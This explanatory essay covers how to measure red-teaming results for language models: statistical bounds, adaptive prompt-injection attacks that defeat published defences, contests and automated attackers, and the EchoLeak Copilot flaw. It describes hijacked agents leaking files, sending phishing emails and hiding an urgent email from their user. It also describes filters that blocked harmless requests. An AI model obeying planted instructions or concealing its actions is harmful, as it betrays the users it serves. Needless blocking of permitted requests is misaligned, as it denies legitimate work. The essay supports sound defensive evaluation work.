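Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. Let p be the unknown chance that the chatbot fails on any one prompt. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the harder it is to explain a clean run as luck, so we can ask how large p could be before the chance of a clean run drops to 5 percent:

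(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate at least 95 percent of tests of n trials would have produced at least one failure.

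For 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3 percent. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but if people use the chatbot a million times a day, the clean test is consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester needs three million clean trials. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs over 50 percent more trials to reach the same bound.

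As Marcel Böhme noted in *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the tester's tools can detect. If an automated judge misses half of the real failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. In *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a language model judged the results of a jailbreak test correctly 92 percent of the time. That accuracy is good enough to compare models, but not to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

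The rule also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. A developer can make this roughly true for accidental failures by testing a random sample of the prompts that users send, but it is false for attackers. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a billion makes the chatbot fail. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and at a million uses a day, ordinary users will hit it about once every three years. But an attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time and succeed 100 percent of the time, even though the bound of 0.3 percent was correct for ordinary users.

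### Estimating the failures nobody has found

A red team usually finds some failures and then wants to know how much it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to Böhme's *STADS* (2018). They estimated the chance that the next trial would reveal something new by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials.

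For example, suppose a red team draws 2,000 prompts at random from a large pool of attacks, and 60 of them succeed. The team sorts the successes by the trick they use. Two tricks account for 48 of them, three tricks work twice each, and six work once each. The Good-Turing estimate is 6/2,000, or 0.3 percent. Even if the developer completely blocked all eleven known tricks, about three in every thousand attacks from the same pool would still succeed, using tricks the team has never seen.

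We can see why this works by treating each trial in turn as if it were the last. That trial would have revealed a new trick only if no other trial had used the same one, which is true of six of the 2,000 trials.

Böhme also gives formulas that help a tester decide whether to continue. A rough estimate of the number of undiscovered types is the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number of types seen twice. In the example, this is 36/6, so about six tricks remain. Another 2,000 prompts would reveal about four of them and reduce the chance of a new discovery to roughly 0.1 percent.

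Estimates from such small counts are rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses Good-Turing to analyse how models make up facts, quotes a guarantee that holds whatever the true frequencies are. With 2,000 trials and 95 percent confidence, it places the true figure within about 11 percentage points of the estimate, a margin too wide to be much help when the estimate is 0.3 percent. In practice, Good-Turing seems to perform close to the best possible, according to *STADS*.

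Böhme wanted to use the method for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He describes meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices such as implanted defibrillators. The certification scheme did not specify how long to run the fuzzer or how much remaining risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

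A fuzzer may find no errors, so Böhme counts program behaviours instead, such as the branches each input reaches. An undiscovered error would also be a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of seeing an error. He borrowed the approach from ecologists. In one ecological survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare of rainforest, and they still had to estimate how many species they had missed.

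Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software can behave very differently on two similar inputs, so testers have little reason to extrapolate from one to the other. Böhme's partial answer is that these estimates depend only on how often the tester is still seeing something new, so they do not require smooth behaviour.

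These estimators require the chance of finding each thing to stay the same during the test. Many fuzzers learn from earlier results, which makes them more likely to hit a given error over time. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz developed new estimators for this case in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) and found that existing ones significantly understated the remaining risk. The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) traces one such error to parts of a program that only ever run together, which the usual method counts as separate discoveries.

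Human red-teamers also learn as they go, so the first of these problems applies to them. A further problem is that language models have no agreed equivalent of program branches, so a red team that finds no failures has little to count. If it does find some, the estimate depends on how finely the team sorts them, because a team that treats every wording as a separate trick will have many more tricks that it saw only once.

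### Forecasting rare failures in language models

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once. A tester who tries the prompt once will probably record a failed jailbreak. Jones and colleagues instead measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour.

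The highest of these probabilities rises in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows. The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
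4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the rarer prompts that will turn up when many more people use the model.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line here.

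The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That margin is wide, but a developer who had seen no failures in 900 prompts would otherwise have little basis for estimating the risk. When forecasting the risk from the single most dangerous prompt, the method underestimated it 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on average behaviour.

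Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

Measuring these probabilities can take a lot of computation. In most experiments, the team reduced it by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. But a model can word the same instructions in many ways. To count all useful answers, the team had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in all, for a fairly small experiment.

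The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. The method also assumes, like the rule of three, that later prompts resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues had a language model write the prompts from a fixed instruction, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their prompts in response to the model.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

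Developers have begun to publish how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. In late 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a system card, a document describing the model and how it was tested. The card includes results from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection attacks on agents that use tools. Gray Swan collected the attacks from an online arena where thousands of expert red-teamers compete, and selected ones that had worked on several models. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten, and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

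If the attempts were independent, like rolls of a die, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ. This gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100. The first figure is close to the result, but the second is much too high.

The gap suggests that some targets are much harder than others. A simple model fits all three figures. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of working in 63 percent of cases and no chance in the rest. An attacker would then succeed 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 34 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. But this does not show that the remaining 37 percent of cases are safe. The model would fit almost as well if attempts on them worked once in 5,000 tries, and an attacker who tried 10,000 times would then succeed in most of them. The gap could also arise because many attacks are variations on the same idea,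 so when one fails, the others probably will too.

Narisetty and colleagues present the same three figures as results for coding agents, but the figures did not come from Anthropic's coding test. In that test, when the model used extended thinking, an attacker succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 10 percent of the time with 200.

Anthropic retired Gray Swan's benchmark in 2026, because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a newer benchmark with 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios. Gray Swan built it together with Anthropic, other developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. Success again grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent:

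| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | More attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older (2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older (2025) | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer (2026) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer (2026) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Newer (2026) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

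The two benchmarks use different attacks, so the drop from 33.6 to 2 percent does not measure progress. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is clearer because both models faced the same attacks. The benchmark also stops at 15 attempts, and the results for Opus 4.5 show how much can change between 10 and 100 attempts.

Jailbreaks also succeed more often when the attacker persists. VentureBeat reported that when the testing company Promptfoo evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent in conversations with several turns.

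A system can look much safer if testers count successful attempts rather than scenarios with at least one success. In the 2026 coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, only 0.56 percent of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. The success rate per attempt is more relevant to a company that would notice and block an attacker after a few tries, and the number of scenarios is more relevant to one that would not.

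This also affects the rule of three. In a test of agents that use a web browser, professional red-teamers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, and none succeeded. If we treat all 1,290 attempts as independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.23 percent. But attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, so counting scenarios is more cautious. That gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent on the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten similar attempts would succeed.

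### The cost of finding and fixing failures

An attacker can reword a blocked prompt in seconds, and there are far too many possible prompts for a developer to block them one by one. A useful fix therefore has to cover a whole family of prompts, including ones nobody has tried, and the developer has to test whether it does.

Repeated testing takes a lot of people and computing. VentureBeat lists more than 400 external testers for OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's coding test involved 8,000 attempts for each combination of model and settings, and the published comparison covers 14 combinations, or 112,000 attempts on 40 scenarios. Smaller teams have to run fewer tests. Lempinen and colleagues started from a published set of 560 attacks and kept 25, because running hundreds of similar attacks is not always feasible. They also point out that one run is not enough when a model's answers vary, so even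 a short test has to be run several times.

Developers have to repeat much of this work for every new model, since robustness does not reliably carry over. In Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 percent of the time against Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, so neither figure could have been predicted from the other. Testing can also lag behind releases. Earlier system cards had included results from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to attack the newest model, but Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card.

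Fixes can also block harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and the development of advanced AI models. When a filter is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this happened to about 5 percent of ordinary queries. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded it on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, and another firm, Vals AI, reported that nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

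Most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter blocks 5 percent of all requests, then at least 499 of every 500 blocked requests are harmless. Mowshowitz nevertheless defended the filters, arguing that without them Anthropic would not have released the model and everyone would have had to use the older one all the time.

Developers can reduce unnecessary blocking. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. The reduction was about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology. This suggests that many of the earlier blocks added little or no safety.

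A model's own refusals involve a similar trade-off. In the Opus 5 system card's test of coding agents, Sonnet 5 refused 92 percent of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89 percent. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 92 percent of legitimate security requests, compared with 99.8 percent for Opus 5. The models differ in other ways, so greater caution may not explain the whole difference.

### Making attacks expensive

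After red-teaming more than 100 products at Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the work of securing an AI system is never complete. They do not think developers can rule out every attack, but they want an attack to cost more than the attacker can gain from it. They recommend repeated cycles of breaking a system, fixing it and trying to break it again.

Several of their other lessons are about how to use a testing budget. Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, so testers should start with what a real attacker would try first. Automated tools can test far more cases than people can, but people still have to decide which harms matter in a particular product and judge answers that require knowledge of, for example, medicine or another culture. The team also distinguishes red-teaming, which can discover new harms, from benchmarking, which measures harms already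 defined.

Apostol Vassilev of NIST holds a similar view. At a meeting of security specialists described in Sharon Goldman's *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (2026), he said the aim is an equilibrium in which new exploits are "difficult and costly" for attackers to find. He thinks businesses should keep testing and updating their guardrails, and also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

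Testing is better suited to this goal than to proving that a system is secure. If n attempts to break the system all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the success rate, so an attacker who searches in the same way will need more than n/3 attempts on average. After 300,000 failed attempts, the developer can be fairly confident that this attacker would need at least 100,000 on average. At ten cents per attempt, that would cost $10,000, which would deter a prankster but not someone hoping to empty a company's bank account.

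The estimate fails if the attacker has a better method than the tester, as the designers of HAWK discovered. Attackers can also spread the cost of finding an attack over many victims. Anthropic notes that one injection planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the developer has to compare that cost with the attack's total value across all those agents.

### Does cheap AI help defenders or attackers more?

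AI systems can now run many of these attacks, which makes each attempt cheaper for both developers and attackers. If a developer spends $300,000 on automated attempts and they all fail, the same reasoning as before implies that an attacker with the same tools should expect to spend at least $100,000. The price of a single attempt does not affect this result. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the developer can run ten times as many for the same money, and the attacker will need ten times as many to succeed. But if the developer keeps running the same number of tests, the attacker's expected cost will drop to a tenth.

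Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it, and can make thousands of attempts without worrying about detection. Anthropic describes its own tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and risk exposure each time they try. However, a developer has to look for every serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one. An attacker can also wait for a better AI model and use it against a system that the developer tested with an older one.

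Rob van der Veer, a founder of the AI Exchange at the security community OWASP, told Goldman that AI is shifting the balance towards attackers. Models like Anthropic's Mythos can find weaknesses in AI systems quickly and at scale, often before the developers know about them.

Experience with the Firefox browser is more encouraging for defenders. Mozilla, its maker, used successive Claude models to find and fix bugs for much of 2026. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, so the earlier searches had missed a good deal. But once Mozilla fixes a bug, an attacker with the same model can no longer find it in browsers that have installed the update.

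Defenders of language models benefit less from each discovery, because they have to retrain the model or adjust a filter and hope that the change also covers attacks they have not seen. Attacks that take few resources will help defenders more than attackers only if such fixes generalise well.

Anthropic's results offer some evidence that they can. In the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent for Opus 5, both with extended thinking. Part of that drop may be misleading, because Gray Swan's automated attacker had learned its attacks on earlier models and reused them on the new one. But the rate fell similarly, from 7.14 to 0.54 percent, in a test of agents that operate a computer, where the attacker had optimised its attacks directly against the test cases.

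## How tested defences fare against attackers who adapt

Anthropic's test of agents that operate computers is informative because the attacker tailored its attacks to that test. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against a particular defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. Static tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and the designers of many published defences have relied on them.

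### Three meanings of "known failures"

Critics of red-teaming often say that it finds only known failures, but "known" is ambiguous here. Suppose that last year an email got an office assistant to leak a file by presenting the leak as a step the assistant had to complete before it could answer its user. A tester could replay this known attack by sending the same email to this year's assistant. The tester could also find a new instance of a known kind of failure by writing a new email around the same trick and revising it until it worked. Or the tester could discover a new kind of failure by thinking of a trick that nobody had described before.

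Benchmarks mostly replay attacks. Automated search can find many new instances, as can people who adjust their attempts after seeing how the target responds. Discovering a new kind of attack is the hardest to plan for, and there is little evidence that large tests often do it.

The criticism is therefore a fair one of benchmarks, but less so of adaptive tests. An attacker doesn't need to invent a new kind of attack if a new instance of a known kind will work.

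### Twelve defences that had done well in tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. They tested two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

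The defences belong to four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
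- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test to see whether the input has changed what the model does.

All the attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best ones to write the next batch. The team automated this in three ways. One method used the model's internal numbers to choose which tokens to change. Another used reinforcement learning, which trained an attacking model by rewarding it for better attacks. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising candidates. The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

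The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 percent success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, but the evolutionary search reached 96 percent. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

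The results of the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios show that the static test revealed little. The fixed attack in the table is a standard one that comes with the benchmark, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
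|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence switched on. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that all seven defences were perfect on that model, when the test could not show whether they had any effect.

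Of the filters tested on Gemini, PIGuard held up best, with an attack success rate of 71 percent, but the agent then completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay even this robust if adjusted to raise fewer false alarms.

### Why the defences failed

Many attacks that got past the filters read like routine office notes, for example about a company procedure. A filter that checks such a note out of context cannot block it without also blocking many genuine ones. Combining several filters did not solve the problem, though Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

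The training defences failed because a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns to resist those attacks, and an attacker can then look for others. Researchers already knew of this problem from image classifiers, where training produced meaningful robustness only when a program kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then only against the types of attack used in training.

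Attackers did better against the defence MELON when they knew its design. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise the material that the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material itself probably caused the action, and MELON flags it. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design wrote instructions meant to apply only in the first run, and succeeded in 95 percent. MELON's protection therefore depended partly on the attacker not knowing the design, whereas cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883 that the attacker knows how the system works.

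### How much the twelve results prove

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Attacks that used reinforcement learning made at least 160 tries at each target. The attackers also had more information than many real ones would, including a filter's confidence scores for whether a text was malicious.

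The search could make up to 800 tries in each scenario, but successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. At ten cents a try, 110 tries would cost $11. The large budget therefore does not explain most of the gap between the static and adaptive results on AgentDojo.

The 12 results can't be ranked against each other because the benchmarks and attack methods differ. The team followed each defence's original test where it could and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. It left out designs that fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, since the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The paper is strong evidence against prompting, training and filtering as these 12 defences used them, but not against those designs.

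The researchers conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This is the weaker third premise applied to defences. Failed attacks are stronger evidence for a defence when the attackers know its design, so a 2 percent success rate for an old set of attacks is weak evidence of how the defence will perform against new ones.

### The US government's agent-hijacking test

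A small government test had found a similar gap nine months earlier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking". Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had.

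CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The benchmark's own strongest attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 percent.

The final measurement was made on separate tasks to check whether the new attacks worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulate travel booking, banking and a messaging service. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the target system.

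CAISI also found that the benchmark had left out some serious harms. CAISI staff added tasks in which the attacker tries to make the agent run a program from an unknown web address, send out all of a user's files, or email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent frequently complied in all three cases. Adaptive attacks on the original benchmark would not have revealed this, because it did not include these tasks.

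### What fixed attacks can still show

Static tests are still useful for finding weak models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including some small and older ones, on a benchmark of 56 attack scenarios built from templates. It placed the attacks in files, program output and other material that an agent reads while working at the command line. The attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average, and between 3.2 and 41.9 percent of the time for individual models. A model that fails 40 percent of the time against ready-made attacks is clearly unsafe for this work, so testers can rule it out without the extra work of an adaptive test.

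Good results are harder to draw conclusions from. On a subset of cases where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the average success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent by adding protective instructions to the prompt. Such instructions might help against attackers who copy existing attacks. But Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also change the prompt, and they had done well against fixed attacks on some models before the search broke them.

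### Public contests

A contest lets many people adapt to the same targets at once. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers among the sponsors. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Contestants repeatedly got every model to produce each of the behaviours they were targeting, such as leaking another patient's medical records.

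Contestants could attack by chatting with the agent or by planting instructions in material it read. Planted instructions worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for chat. The two kinds of attack did not always have the same targets, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that these agents were worse at recognising whose instructions to follow than at refusing a user who openly asked for something forbidden.

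Gray Swan ran a second contest in late 2025 that covered only planted instructions. The organisers added the condition that, in most scenarios, the agent also had to hide its actions from the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one example, the agent marks an urgent email about a contract deadline as read, then gives the user a cheerful summary of the inbox that leaves the email out.

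The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for this type of attack, in which the attacker has only one message.

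The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the contest. Contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, though many were probably reusing the same ideas.

CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not always more secure. It suggests that companies could use contest results to choose between models. This seems a better use of the results than certifying any one model as safe.

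### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A developer who builds a static test therefore has to consider where its attacks came from. A strong model can get a perfect score on attacks developed against weak models, but that score is almost no evidence of how the model would fare against attacks developed for strong ones. Attacks that have beaten the strongest available model make a much harder test, at least until developers start training against them.

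That seems to have happened within a year. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, asked whether this meant developers had solved prompt injection.

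### Stronger attackers in 2026

Kurakin and colleagues set up 16 AI agents in eight teams to attack each target together. The agents shared notes, could see the best attempts so far, and received partial credit for getting close, such as when the target used the right tool with the wrong details. Each agent could make 20 attempts, for a total of 320.

The team tried this on 100 scenarios. When weaker Gemini models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

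These results show how a statistical bound can mislead. By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the share of similar scenarios in which the attack would succeed. That bound was reasonable for the weaker attackers, but a stronger model succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios against the same target with the same number of attempts.

The leading open-weight models did far worse. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted the strongest attacker in only one of 100 scenarios.

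The figures come from tests in which Google's defences outside the model were switched off and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health readings when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model respects the user's authority, separately from whether it recognises danger. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. But a model that follows an attacker's harmless instruction might still refuse to send out someone's bank details, so 34 percent is probably too high an estimate for serious harm.

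The team also ran a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the team broke an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each. An attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2 of 80. Without the outside defences, the strongest attacker had broken Gemini 3.6 Flash in all but one of the 100 other scenarios. The outside defences may explain part of the difference, but the attacker, its budget and the goals also differed.

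### Have programs overtaken people?

Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people were still better than programs at this work. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that both had attempted, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours people, because it sets hundreds of contestants against a single run of the program. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

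OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, did better than people in at least one setting. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by having it attack a varied group of models that were training at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for making one of them fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

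The researchers then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, which differed from those in its training. It found more successful attacks than the human contestants had. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the contestants when limited to writing a single attack.

OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model to prompt injection up to then. New attacks appeared throughout training, an approach that had already worked for image classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 20 percent of the time on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as far from solved.

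### Do these tests discover new kinds of attack?

There is good evidence that adaptive tests find new instances of known kinds of attack. In one kind, the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. Zou and colleagues listed this trick among the common strategies in the spring 2025 contest. It had the highest success rate of any strategy in the late 2025 contest, and GPT-Red used an elaborate version of it in 2026. Developers had known about the trick for more than a year by then, but attackers were still finding versions that worked.

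The evidence for new kinds of attack is weaker. Nasr and colleagues looked through the attacks from their automated search and noticed no completely new strategy. The attacks used other languages, unusual formats, coded text and fake system messages, all of which people had used before.

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their contest into 27 strategies. They used AI models to describe the strategies in each submission, grouped more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to a short list. If one contestant had invented a new strategy, it might well have been grouped with the most similar familiar one, which could have hidden it.

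Kurakin and colleagues found a small hint that automated attackers can build up their own methods. Their agents normally start with a library of strategies that worked in the past. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon did almost as well with an empty library as with a full one. When it started with an empty library and could add each success, the share of scenarios in which the target resisted 150 attempts fell from 35 to 5 percent. The agents clearly learned something that carried over between scenarios, but the strategies may have been new only to the library.

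### Flaws in products that people were using

Tests in simulated offices don't establish what happens with real products. The best-known case involving a real product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. The security company Aim Security made it public in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send company data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

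According to Aim, the email got past a filter that Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection. It also got around a conventional security measure, a fixed rule that restricted which web addresses Copilot's answers could load images from. The rule was easier to reason about than the filter, but one of the Microsoft services it permitted would pass requests on to other sites.

Microsoft's red team had already attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products, but we can't infer from this whether anyone had tried this particular route. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. It did not explain in its public notice whether the repair changed the filter, the rule or a more fundamental part of the design.

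In 2026, outside researchers at Adversa AI also found a jailbreak that got harmful requests past the safeguards of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, according to SecurityWeek. It worked because a filter judges the text of a prompt without carrying out the instructions in it. The team reported the attack to xAI on 3 June and tried twice in August to coordinate publication, but had received no response when SecurityWeek wrote about it. The team could not report it through Google's vulnerability programme, which does not cover jailbreaks.

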